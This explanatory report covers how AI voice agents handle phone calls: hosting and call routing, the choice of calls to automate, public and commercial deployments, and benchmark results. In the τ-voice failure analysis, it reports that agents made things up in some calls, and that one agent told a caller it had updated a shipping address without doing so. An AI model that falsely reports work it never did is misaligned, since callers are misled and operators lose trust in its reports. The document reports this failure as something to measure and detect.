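# Running AI voice agents on the phone: reliability, monitoring and human oversight

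## How a hosted AI model takes part in a phone call

A voice agent is software that uses an AI model to hold a spoken conversation and can take actions for the caller, such as moving a booking or looking up an order. Companies use voice agents on ordinary phone lines to do work once done by receptionists or "press 1 for sales" menus. Yelp, for instance, uses one to answer calls about reservations and food orders, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

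A company that answers calls with an AI agent can rent access to a model that runs on another firm's computers instead of owning one. The company's software then connects to the model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. So at least four parties take part in each call, and each sees a different part of it.

The caller can hear the agent, talk over it, press keys and hang up, but cannot see the systems that produce its speech. The phone carrier connects the call to the internet. It is often a specialist firm such as Twilio or Telnyx, which converts calls into internet traffic using SIP, the standard protocol for setting up, transferring and ending internet calls. The carrier knows both phone numbers, carries sound in both directions and routes the call as its customer has instructed, but does not control what the agent says.

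The operator is the organisation that puts the voice agent on its phone line and is responsible for it. It decides which calls to take, writes the agent's instructions, chooses the model and the voice, and keeps the customer records and the power to change them. The model provider hosts the AI model and sells access to it. The caller's speech goes to the provider's servers and the reply comes from them, so the provider can intervene without asking the operator. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes moderation that cuts off the agent while it is speaking or ends the session. A provider can also change the model while a service is running. In May 2026, Amazon Web Services rolled out an updated version of its speech model, Nova 2 Sonic, to every region within a week and told operators that they had nothing to change (AWS, 2026).

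### One call, from dialling to hang-up

OpenAI's GPT-Live is a good example because the company has documented each step. OpenAI launched the model in its ChatGPT app on July 8, 2026. It opened the model to developers on September 10, with support for phone calls and a price of $0.05 a minute for the voice model alone.

Suppose a woman rings a restaurant to move her table from Friday to Thursday. The restaurant has already pointed its SIP trunk, the internet phone line it rents from the carrier, at OpenAI's servers, so her call arrives there. Before anything answers the call, OpenAI sends a signed notice, called a webhook, to the restaurant's own server. The notice contains the SIP headers, which normally include the number she seems to be calling from, and an identifier for the call. The server checks the signature and discards duplicates, since the same notice can arrive twice. The number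 can match a customer's file even when someone else is calling, and OpenAI tells operators to treat the headers as "untrusted caller metadata, not authorization".

The server now either rejects the call with a standard phone status, such as "busy", or accepts it and sends the session's configuration. The configuration sets the model, the voice, the instructions, and how the model will get help with harder work. An operator who wants to change the voice or model during the call has to start a new session.

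Once the session is running, audio flows between the carrier and OpenAI, and the restaurant's server opens a second connection to the same session, called the sideband. The server uses it to receive a running transcript of both speakers, notices of key presses and requests for action, and to send commands. A server that connects late can miss the start of the conversation, so OpenAI advises operators who need the full conversation to connect early.

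The woman explains what she wants. GPT-Live handles only the talking, so it passes the job to a second model or program in the background, a step known as delegation. To use the booking system, the background model issues a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies the details (this booking, Thursday, same time). The model cannot change the booking directly, so the restaurant's server checks the request against its own rules, makes the change and returns a result. OpenAI explains that when it hosts the background model, the server must answer every outstanding tool call and then send an explicit command before that model continues. GPT-Live then tells the woman that her table has moved. She can keep talking throughout. If she interrupts with "actually, leave it", the agent may fall silent, but the background work continues until the restaurant's software cancels it.

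The call ends when the woman hangs up or the server sends a hang-up command. The server can also transfer her to a member of staff by giving OpenAI an address to pass to the carrier. OpenAI closes a session that reaches its time limit, triggers a safety filter or loses its connection. A closing event records the reason and the seconds used. If that event never arrives, the operator has to log the ending as unconfirmed.

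For an outbound call, the operator's server first creates the session and gives OpenAI the number to dial and the operator's login for the carrier. A reply confirming that the session exists does not mean that anyone has picked up. OpenAI also warns against automatic retries after a timeout, because each request places a new call and may ring the same person twice.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its developer documentation, takes calls along much the same path. In the procedure that SpaceXSI's *SIP Phone Calls* gives, the operator's server receives a signed notice, joins the call and configures the agent from there, without a separate acceptance request. Digits that the caller keys in collect in a buffer and reach the model as text once the caller presses #, waits 2.5 seconds or starts to speak.

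### Two routes for the sound

In the restaurant example, the woman's voice went from the carrier to OpenAI without passing through the restaurant's server. OpenAI calls this direct SIP. The alternative is an audio bridge, in which the carrier sends the sound to the operator's application, which relays it to the model and sends the reply back to the carrier.

Direct SIP leaves the operator much less to build than a bridge does. A bridge has to run two connections at once, translate between them, and track the speech queued to play so that it can clear the queue when the caller interrupts. It also has to keep calls apart. Picovoice's *Telephony and Real-Time Transport for Voice Agents*, a guide from a company that sells speech software, warns that each piece of audio needs the identifier of its call. Without one, a caller's words can end up in another caller's conversation on a busy line.

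A bridge gives the operator control over what the caller hears, because it can hold back, mute or drop the agent's speech. With direct SIP, the operator's server receives copies of the audio in both directions through the sideband, but OpenAI states that "a sideband alone does not control playback". The copies of the agent's speech can also have gaps, and they don't show when the caller heard it. The server can instruct the model to stop, but the caller may already have heard the sentence by then. An operator who must vet the agent's words before the caller hears them therefore needs a bridge or another audio relay.

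Operators can get much of a bridge ready-made. OpenAI's *GPT-Live partner integrations* lists LiveKit, Twilio, Telnyx and Daily/Pipecat, all of which connect calls or audio streams to the model. Amazon's speech model works with a similar set of firms and with Amazon Connect, the company's own call-centre product. AWS says these integrations handle audio formats and open and close sessions. Using a hosted platform may mean that one more company handles the caller's voice.

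### Three designs for the agent

Engineers have three main ways to turn a caller's speech into a spoken reply. They differ in speed, naturalness, and how much of the process the operator can inspect.

The oldest design is the cascade, a chain of separate models. One transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice feature worked this way. Since everything passes through text, the operator can read or change it at each stage. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends the cascade to operators who want to run policy checks before the language model responds, or to generate speech only after the software has reached an approved answer. However, each handoff adds delay, and the cascade loses whatever a transcript leaves out. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) lists tone and pacing among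 the losses. Uberti and Malkani work at OpenAI, which sells the cascade's successor. OpenAI still documents the cascade, and Google (2026) lists voice agent cascades among the uses of a speech synthesis model it released in September.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no text stage in between. In the turn-based form, which OpenAI offers through its Realtime API, the model starts its reply only after a separate detector decides that the caller has finished. The operator still gets transcripts and sees each request the model makes to the operator's systems before carrying it out, but the operator's software can no longer step in between hearing and answering. Because the model doesn't work from the transcript, the transcript can contain an error that the model did not make, or look correct where the model misheard.

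GPT-Live is full duplex: it can listen and speak at the same time, and it needs no separate turn detector. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It passes deeper reasoning to a background model. Uberti and Malkani describe two paths, one for sound and one for delegated work, so that a slow lookup doesn't stall the conversation. The voice model can keep the conversation going for a short while, though they concede that it cannot hide an arbitrarily long delay.

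How much the operator sees of the delegated work depends on who runs it. Under what OpenAI calls Responses delegation, OpenAI hosts the background model, gives it the conversation and sends its results directly to the voice model. The operator can watch the events and runs its own functions, but does not approve the results first. Under client delegation, the operator's application can run any model or program, from any company, and can correct, redact or discard a result before the voice model receives it. This takes more work than it may seem, because the event that announces a delegation contains an identifier and a time but no description of the task. The operator's software has to work out from the transcript what the caller wanted.

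That transcript arrives in fragments with approximate times. OpenAI's launch announcement advertised built-in turn detection, but its guide to sessions says that no event marks the end of a turn in the transcript, so the operator has to group the fragments into turns. OpenAI had to solve the same problem for ChatGPT. According to Uberti and Malkani, a server there keeps a provisional version of the conversation for the screen and a final one for the logs.

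GPT-Live paraphrases the background results it receives, so an operator who reviews every result has approved the facts but not the wording. A background answer can also be finished without the caller having heard it. During a long call, the model may run short of working memory, which holds 128,000 tokens, the small units into which it divides text and sound. When the memory is more than 90% full, OpenAI starts a replacement voice engine within the same session and gives it the original instructions plus at most 8,192 tokens of the conversation, part of which may be a summary. OpenAI designed the switch so that the caller hears no break, but details from early in the call may be lost, so the operator has to keep confirmed facts in its own records.

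Operators accept this partly because it spares them a lot of engineering. Tony Stoyanov, chief technology officer of a company whose voice agents talk with patients, reports in OpenAI's September announcement that replacing a cascade with GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code. This is a customer's testimonial on a sales page, but it is believable that the switch reduced the amount of code. The switch also moved steps that Stoyanov's engineers could once read and alter into OpenAI's model.

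The other large providers offer speech-to-speech models with some of the same abilities. Google released its current models, Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, on September 15, 2026, and the Extended Thinking version reasons in the background during the conversation. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, the API provides text transcripts of both sides. Google also lets functions run while the conversation continues, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list three policies for handling the results: SILENT, WHEN_IDLE and INTERRUPT. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic can also use tools without holding up the conversation, and AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic for real-time conversational AI* (2025) describes a setting for how sensitive the model is to pauses. xAI's current model is Grok Voice 3.0, which SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*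 (2026) date to October 14. Background work is therefore no longer limited to full-duplex systems, and on any of these services, an action may be under way while the agent is talking about something else.

### How a call differs from a text chat

OpenAI tells developers that, once they have chosen how to handle the audio, they can design the rest of a voice agent as they would for text. This is fair advice for tools and business rules, but less helpful for dealing with mistakes. A chat service can hold back a reply while a filter checks it, or replace a message afterwards. On the phone, the caller has already heard the sentence, so the agent can only correct itself aloud. Even when an operator intercepts speech before the caller hears it, the discarded words stay in the model's context, and the model may carry on as if the caller had heard them.

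A long silence is also a failure in itself. Unlike someone typing a question, a caller can't see that the program is working, so the gap is hard to tell from a dropped line. Picovoice advises operators to track from the first day how many callers give up during a silence. Agents fill the gap with phrases such as "I'm checking", which OpenAI recommends timing separately from the answer the caller needs. GPT-Live may also stay silent at the start of a call, even when it has been instructed to greet the caller first.

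Phone audio is poor because calls on the public phone network use a standard called G.711, which samples the voice 8,000 times a second. Sampling captures frequencies only up to half its rate, so the model never receives anything above 4,000 hertz, including part of the energy in consonants. Converting the audio to a higher rate afterwards does not restore those frequencies. Results on clean, wideband recordings are therefore a weak guide to how well an agent will recognize a surname or a booking code over the phone. Some internet routes can carry better audio. xAI accepts a wideband format, G.722, and OpenAI requires the more flexible Opus format for outbound calls, but neither format can restore what an ordinary phone line has already removed.

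Checking the agent's speech before the caller hears it delays the reply, because the operator has to buffer the audio, wait for its transcript and run the check before releasing the sound. For most applications, OpenAI instead recommends letting the conversation continue while checks run in parallel, and blocking any action that needs approval until its check has passed. A caller may not notice if a booking change waits a second for approval, but will usually notice the same delay in a spoken reply.

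## Deciding which calls a voice agent should take

An operator can check a booking change before it takes effect far more easily than it can check a sentence before the caller hears it. Much of the risk in a voice agent therefore depends on what its callers want, and the operator's first decision is which calls the agent may finish alone, which it may only begin, and which should go straight to a person.

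Deciding which calls a voice agent should take requires a list of the calls that come in. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (a PSAP is a centre that takes emergency calls) describes how Arlington County, Virginia, compiled one before automating its non-emergency line. The county connected the line to Amazon software that told callers to dial 911 in an emergency and then asked why they were calling. Staff sorted the answers into groups of similar requests, which the county could later use to direct callers.

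Simple requests can make up a large share of the calls a phone line receives. Karl Fasold, who runs New Orleans's 911 emergency line and 311 city information line, told Government Technology that half of the 311 calls only require information. Britain's non-emergency police number, 101, receives 20 million calls a year, and about four million of them should go to another service, such as a local council or the power-cut helpline, according to the government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*.

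### Four questions about each type of call

The operator can then ask four questions about each type of call on the list:

- How bad would an error be? The worst plausible mistake matters more here than the typical one.
- Can the operator undo it, and at what cost to the caller?
- Would the caller notice? A caller who hears the agent read back the wrong day can object at once. An error that nobody notices goes on doing damage, and because it produces no complaint, the service looks better than it is.
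- How soon could a person step in? The operator should compare this with how quickly harm would follow. Ringing back within an hour is soon enough for a disputed bill but far too late for a heart attack.

A voice agent can take a call alone if an error would do little harm, or if the caller would notice the error and the operator could reverse it. If an error would be serious and hard to reverse, the agent can gather the details, but a person or a check outside the conversation should approve the action. A person should take the call from the start if harm could occur before anyone could join.

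| Call | Worst plausible error | Can the operator undo it? | Would the caller notice? | When must a person step in? | Role of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wasted trip | No, but it costs little | On arrival | The same day | Answers alone |
| Appointment change | A lost or missed appointment | Usually, if someone spots it in time | Yes, if the agent reads the new booking back | Before the appointment | Makes the change once the caller confirms it |
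| Bank transfer | Money goes to a thief | Often not | The account holder may not even be on the call | Before the money leaves | Collects the details only |
| Medical danger or risk of suicide | A death | No | Perhaps not | Within seconds | Passes the call on at once |

Questions about opening hours are the easiest to handle, though an outdated entry misleads every caller who asks until someone corrects it. Other requests for information can sound just as simple but carry far more risk. A caller who asks whether she qualifies for a survivor's benefit can't check the answer just by visiting the office, and she may lose money for years if it is wrong.

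Whether a voice agent should handle appointments depends on how easily a mistake can be fixed. A restaurant can usually find another table, but a patient who loses a hospital scan appointment may wait weeks for another, and someone else may have taken the original slot before anyone notices the mistake. An operator can also split a task and automate only the safer part. For example, the 311 agent in New Orleans gives information but can't create a request for city services.

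A caller who asks for a bank transfer may be a thief posing as the customer, and human staff already struggle with this problem. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, used to let people change their bank details by phone if they could recite personal information that the agency held. NTD's *Social Security Misdirected an Estimated $2.2 Million in Benefit Payments, Audit Reveals* (2025) reports that the agency's inspector general found staff had misdirected an estimated $2.2 million. A voice agent that relied on the same questions would have the same weakness and could take many more calls at once. The bank can let the agent collect the amount and the payee, but the approval should come through a channel that a stranger with the customer's personal details can't use.

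Every voice agent needs a rule for recognising emergencies, because a caller in danger may ring any number, including a restaurant's. Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* describes an agent on the county's non-emergency line that answers questions about court dates and parking fines, and recognises words such as "injuries", "weapons" and "crash". It has instructions to transfer anyone who seems to be in danger. A word list alone would miss some emergencies, because a woman may say only that her father has gone grey and won't wake up, and a suicidal caller may mention only that he wants to put his affairs in order. The rule should therefore strongly favour transferring the call, since a missed emergency can be fatal and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of someone's time.

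### What operators hope to gain

Much of the case for voice agents is that they can answer callers who now wait a long time or reach nobody. The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon, run by the Salem Fire department, takes around 500,000 emergency and non-emergency calls a year. Emergencies come first, and other callers had waited on hold for up to 25 minutes, Salem Fire assistant chief Brian Carrara said in OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). The centre was testing an agent for routine matters such as noise complaints, where callers would otherwise often wait on hold.

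An agent can also work when the office is closed. SSA's staff answer its national number from 8 am to 7 pm on weekdays, while its automated services generally run around the clock. Another attraction is the number of languages an agent can support. The agent that Phoenix police put on their non-emergency line in August 2025 supports 36, according to *Phoenix Police AI Call Triage Raises Governance Issues* (Sivesind, 2025), but that number doesn't show how well it understands each one.

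Lee Ann Magoski, the 911 director for Monterey County, California, reported in a fact sheet from the US telecommunications agency NTIA that an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker. Magoski put the cost at $1,000 a month or less. These are the county's own figures, and they don't measure whether the 2,920 callers got what they needed.

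### Social Security's national number

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has run one of the largest deployments. In April 2025 it began using an AI agent to answer calls to its national number. The SSA Office of the Inspector General, an independent auditor, examined the agency's figures in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) and describes the agent as a conversational system that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation of all kinds handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before.

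Callers had trouble when their questions were not among the 74. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. He told KFF Health News, in *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that the agent gave him stock answers to other questions and that pressing keys did nothing. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on such a system but had wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first. She has a stake in that account, but later tests found similar faults.

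AARP, an organisation for older Americans, made about 25 calls to Social Security's AI voice agent in what it calls an unscientific test. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reports that the agent could not answer some basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme with different rules. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid attorney in Philadelphia, told AARP that the agent had cut off some of her organisation's clients after classifying their question as answered, but that it had improved dramatically since its launch. Callers can try to reach a member of staff by saying "agent".

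Many of these errors are hard for a caller to notice, and the agency had no good way to count them. It offered its post-call survey only to callers who had spoken with an employee, 87% of whom said in their responses that their first contact had resolved the issue. SSA does review transcripts and collect comments on its website. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), between May and September 2025 nearly four million people hung up on the automated system before getting help.

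Waiting times improved, but it is unclear how much the agent contributed. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 minutes in July, when SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national number. The average also counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025 the average was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line for an employee waited 19 minutes on average, and a callback took about an hour. The inspector general found the published figures accurate by the agency's definitions and credited the improvement to both the new phone platform and the reassigned staff.

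The Social Security Administration (2026) has since reported a far shorter average wait of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. The average for the whole fiscal year was 5.6 minutes, and call routing and automation handled 40% of calls, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which relays the agency's announcement. In the summer the agency gave the 2024 average as 34 minutes, but in October it gave 28. By either figure waits have fallen a lot, which matters to anyone who needs to speak to a person.

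A quick answer may still leave the problem unsolved. The National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates' *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) reports a survey of 187 advocates and representatives who deal with SSA, nearly half of whom said they could rarely or never settle a client's issue in one contact. Their complaints concern the whole service, including its human staff. Their cases are also likely to be harder than most, and an agent built around common questions is least able to handle such cases.

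### Commonwealth Bank's staffing decision

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many people it still needed after introducing a voice bot to triage incoming calls. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But call volumes were rising, and managers resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review.

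Both statements could be true, since an agent can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more than that. In August the bank told the technology magazine Information Age that its decision had been incorrect. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that the bank let the 45 employees keep their roles, move to other jobs or leave voluntarily. An operator that cuts staff based on early figures also loses the people who would take the calls the agent passes on.

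### Drive-through orders at Taco Bell

Drive-through voice agents, like phone agents, take spoken requests over a noisy channel and enter them in a system. Taco Bell began introducing them in 2023 and had them at more than 500 US restaurants by August 2025, when videos of their mistakes spread widely. One customer seemingly crashed the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. Another asked for a large Mountain Dew, and the agent kept asking what he wanted to drink. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* also reports that, according to the company, the agents had successfully processed two million orders. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, said that people were sometimes better placed to take orders, especially at busy restaurants, and that the company would coach staff on when to monitor the agent or step in.

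Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* reports that Taco Bell then expanded the agents to more than 890 restaurants by July 2026, and that the company said orders took about as long as with staff, or less. But McDonald's withdrew its own system in 2024 after errors that included adding bacon to an ice cream.

Mystery shoppers from Intouch Insight (2025) made 40 visits to each of three restaurant chains, which gives some idea of how much help the agents needed. Employees intervened in 22% of the 120 orders, with rates of 3% at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, a Next Web article strongly favourable to Bojangles' supplier, Hi Auto, presents the gap as evidence in that company's favour. The percentages amount to about one order at Bojangles and twelve at Taco Bell, so the gap is probably real but its exact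 size is uncertain.

A chain can tolerate that much intervention because drive-through ordering does well on all four questions. A wrong drink does little harm, the customer usually notices, and an employee a few steps away can fix it. If a phone agent needed help as often and nobody was listening, many callers would be stuck.

### Non-emergency police lines

Police and emergency centres have adopted voice agents quickly in 2026, nearly always to answer the non-emergency number while people answer 911. On March 6, after a year of onboarding and testing, San Diego County's sheriff put one on a line that receives up to 400,000 calls a year, according to Government Technology. In August, Peel Regional Police announced another for about 300,000 calls a year near Toronto, in *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*. Salt Lake Valley scheduled its launch for December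 4, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

Within that boundary, centres choose calls that can wait. The agent at a centre in Washington State is to take general questions, minor traffic concerns and reports of crimes that are no longer in progress, according to SECOMM's *Aurelian Call Assistant*. Police in Halton, Ontario, say their agent transfers a call immediately if the situation becomes an emergency, if the caller needs translation, or if the agent doesn't understand the caller, detects something unusual or can't meet the request.

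Under those rules, Halton's agent finished few calls alone. Halton Regional Police Service's *SARA AI* reports that the agent has been the first contact for over 41,000 calls since October 2025 and has handled just over 14% of them, roughly 6,000, entirely. Lake County, Indiana, has counted more than 35,000 calls, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026), and La Crosse County, Wisconsin, more than 40,000, according to Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls*. Both totals are for calls "handled", which could mean anything from a greeting to a finished report, so they don't show how many calls the agents finished alone.

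New Orleans uses AI to answer 911 calls only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Fasold, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*). Fasold was responding to a newspaper story in August 2026 that said AI would replace the city's human call-takers. The newspaper corrected the story, but national outlets had already picked it up, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The limits make sense because many people call about the same crash, and these callers would otherwise have to wait. The remaining risk is that someone nearby is calling about a different emergency.

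On non-emergency lines, the worst thing an agent can do is mistake an emergency for a routine matter. An expert told The Pointer (2026) that the real danger with Peel's agent was "the false negative, where that call goes off into the ether", and doubted that the system would cope with the varied ways people in the region speak. Police in Sparks, Nevada, plan to check whether their agent routes calls correctly, as well as how many it keeps away from dispatchers, according to Police1. Someone has to review the calls that the agent ended without transferring them to a person, because a missed emergency would otherwise be counted as a call successfully kept away from dispatchers.

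## How reliably voice agents complete tasks in tests

An agent can finish a call but get the task wrong, so testers have to know the right result in advance and compare it with what the agent did. Researchers do this by inventing customers, giving them records in a mock company database, and having a computer play the caller.

*τ-voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) is one of the most thorough tests of this kind. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. The test has 278 tasks: 114 for a retailer, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecoms company. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address in the same call. The tasks come from an older test for text agents, so the researchers could compare voice and text on the same tasks.

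### How τ-voice scores a call

A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the caller and writes each line from a description of what the customer wants. A speech synthesiser reads the line aloud, and other software makes it sound like a phone call. The agent receives only this audio. It talks to the caller and uses tools to look up and change the company's records, as it would on a real call. The simulation runs in steps of 200 milliseconds, and both sides send audio in every step, so they can talk over each other.

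When the call ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails the task. Another language model checks that the agent told the caller everything the task required. The score, called pass@1, is the share of tasks the agent completes on a single attempt.

Ray and colleagues tested three speech-to-speech models under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, never interrupted and had no background noise, but the audio still went through G.711, the narrowband phone format. In the realistic condition, callers had varied accents, interrupted the agent, coughed, said "mm-hmm" and spoke to other people in the room. There was also traffic or chatter in the background, and the line dropped small pieces of audio.

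On clean calls, Google's model completed 31% of the tasks, OpenAI's 49% and xAI's 51%. On realistic calls, the scores fell to 26%, 35% and 38%. GPT-5, working by text, completed 85%. The three voice models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones do much better. But the test still gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong.

Errors in recognizing speech explain only part of the gap between speech and text. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 54%, about the same as the best voice agent on clean calls. GPT-5 could take as much time as it needed to reason, which a voice agent can't do while someone waits on the line. The gap also depended on the type of business. OpenAI's model completed 71% of the clean retail calls but only 28% of the clean telecom calls, where xAI's model completed 58%.

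### What noise, accents and interruptions cost

To separate the causes, Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks again and added one difficulty at a time to the clean calls.

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With background noise and line faults | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other caller sounds | 33% | 57% | 52% |
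| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the task completion rate by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and other caller sounds by 7, and noise by 4. The effects differed greatly between models. Varied accents reduced the number of successful calls by more than a third for xAI's model but made almost no difference to Google's, which had much more trouble with interruptions.

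Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 114 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about nine points in either direction, so the losses from noise are uncertain, and xAI's apparent gain from interruptions is probably just chance. The overall drop is better established, because the researchers ran the clean and realistic retail calls twice and the difference was statistically significant for all three models.

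The accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive. The results still give an operator a reason to look at more than a model's average score. A service could complete most calls yet fail nearly every caller from one community, and those callers could not tell that others had less trouble.

### Where the failed calls went wrong

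Two people examined 91 failed calls and identified the first serious mistake in each. The calls came from two groups of tasks. In the first, text models succeeded but most of the voice models failed even on clean calls. In the second, most of the voice models succeeded on clean calls but failed on realistic ones. The sample therefore shows the difficulties that speech and realistic conditions add, and leaves out tasks that were also hard for text models.

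The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of the 91 calls, and the simulated caller did in the other 14. Of the agent's mistakes, 29 were errors of logic, such as applying a rule wrongly, and 26 were errors in recognising speech. In another 12, the agent made something up. In the rest, it stopped responding or ran out of time.

The most common obstacle was authentication, in which the agent establishes who is calling. The agents had instructions to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, but they still often got letters wrong. Letters such as F and S are especially easy to confuse over the phone. A single wrong letter can stop the whole call because the agent can't open the customer's account. On realistic calls, some agents went silent after several failed attempts.

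One agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call. A caller has no reason to doubt this and may discover the error only when a parcel goes to the old address. A transcript of the call would not reveal the error either. But the operator's server receives every request to change a record, so its software can detect that none arrived.

Agents also failed on calls that contained several requests, completing one and leaving the others undone. This matters when choosing which calls to give an agent, because one that reliably handles an address change or an item exchange separately may still fail a customer who wants both.

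The simulated caller makes mistakes that lower the agents' scores. In other ways, the simulation is easier than a real call. The company's tools respond instantly, and the simulated caller has a perfect memory and more patience than most real callers, who may hang up if they have to spell their surname a third time.

### Scores for newer models

Voice models improved quickly after the first version of the test. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later summary by the test's developers, puts the best score at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. The April score was about 79% of the best text models' score on the same tasks. The last and largest gain, 29 points in about two months, came from Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, an xAI model that reasons in the background while it talks.

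xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) announced the model on April 23 and its first place on the τ-voice leaderboard, which uses calls with noise, accents and interruptions. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) gives the exact score as 67.3%.

When xAI released version 2.0 in July, Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0* (2026) reported τ-voice scores of 56.5% for the new model and 52.1% for version 1.0, which had scored 67.3% in April. The 15-point difference between version 1.0's two scores suggests that the April and July figures came from different versions of the test or different settings. Version 2.0 looks slightly better than 1.0 within the July set, but comparing its score with the April figure would make xAI's agents appear to have become worse.

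In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 ranked first on a successor test, Tau3. The evaluation covers the airline, retail and telecoms businesses and adds 97 banking tasks in which the agent must search for information and use account tools. Tau3 scores therefore should not be compared directly with τ-voice scores either.

The OpenAI result also comes from two models, GPT-Live-1 and its background model, GPT-6 Astra. In the same announcement, OpenAI suggests a different model, Luna, for high-volume jobs such as scheduling and order updates. An operator that follows this advice can't assume the published score applies to its service. Before comparing products, it should check which background model was used for each score and how much reasoning the test allowed.

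Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 82.6 on a speech index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just ahead of GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 81.5. Despite the percent sign in the headline, 82.6 is an index score, not the percentage of callers' tasks that the model completed.

Providers replace their models faster than researchers can publish careful tests of them. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers on November 19, ten weeks after GPT-Live-1, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026). Old scores probably understate what current models can do. The types of error found in old tests are a better guide to current models than the scores, especially when the same errors appear in later tests.

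### Real voices and changes of mind

Synthetic callers speak more neatly than people do. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 100 recordings of 12 people, including speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. Most spoke into a device's built-in microphone. The recordings contain the pauses, "ums", false starts and corrections of normal speech.

Each recording contains a request that requires one or more tool calls, such as finding a flight and booking it. The agent passes only if it calls exactly the right tools with the right details every time. The tools are mock functions with fixed answers. Because the requests are recorded, the agent can't get answers to follow-up questions, so the test measures how well it understands a request rather than how well it holds a conversation.

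OpenAI's GPT-Realtime passed 60% of the scenarios, compared with 54% for Gemini Live 3.1, 49% for Gemini Live 2.5, 45% for a cascade, 43% for Grok and 41% for Ultravox, an open model. The cascade was the only system that responded to every request, but it took 10.1 seconds on average to give the actual answer. Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.3 seconds but failed to respond to 22 of the 100 recordings.

All the systems had trouble with callers who changed their minds mid-sentence. A caller may ask for a flight to New York and then say "actually, make that Boston", and the agent has to discard the first city before booking. GPT-Realtime handled 59% of these requests correctly, and the cascade only 18%. The researchers describe 21 such scenarios, which is too few for exact comparisons.

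Agents also take a risk when they act before the caller has finished speaking. Grok issued its first tool call before the speaker had finished in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-Realtime. An early tool call saves time if it only runs a search, but if it cancels an order, the caller's correction may come too late.

Longer requests were harder as well. GPT-Realtime passed 75% of the single-step scenarios and 43% of the hardest ones, which combined several steps with conflicting conditions. It also passed 96% of the finance scenarios but only 31% of the housing ones. Finance and housing requests can both sound routine to a manager deciding what to automate, so the operator has to test each type of call it handles.

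### Harder calls and repeated attempts

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harder tasks. In five settings, callers phone a bank, an insurer, a travel company, a healthcare provider or a logistics firm after its self-service system has refused them. The agent is not allowed to transfer the call, and it has to look up the company's rules, which are not in its instructions. In a sixth setting, the agent guides a pedestrian through an unfamiliar city by voice.

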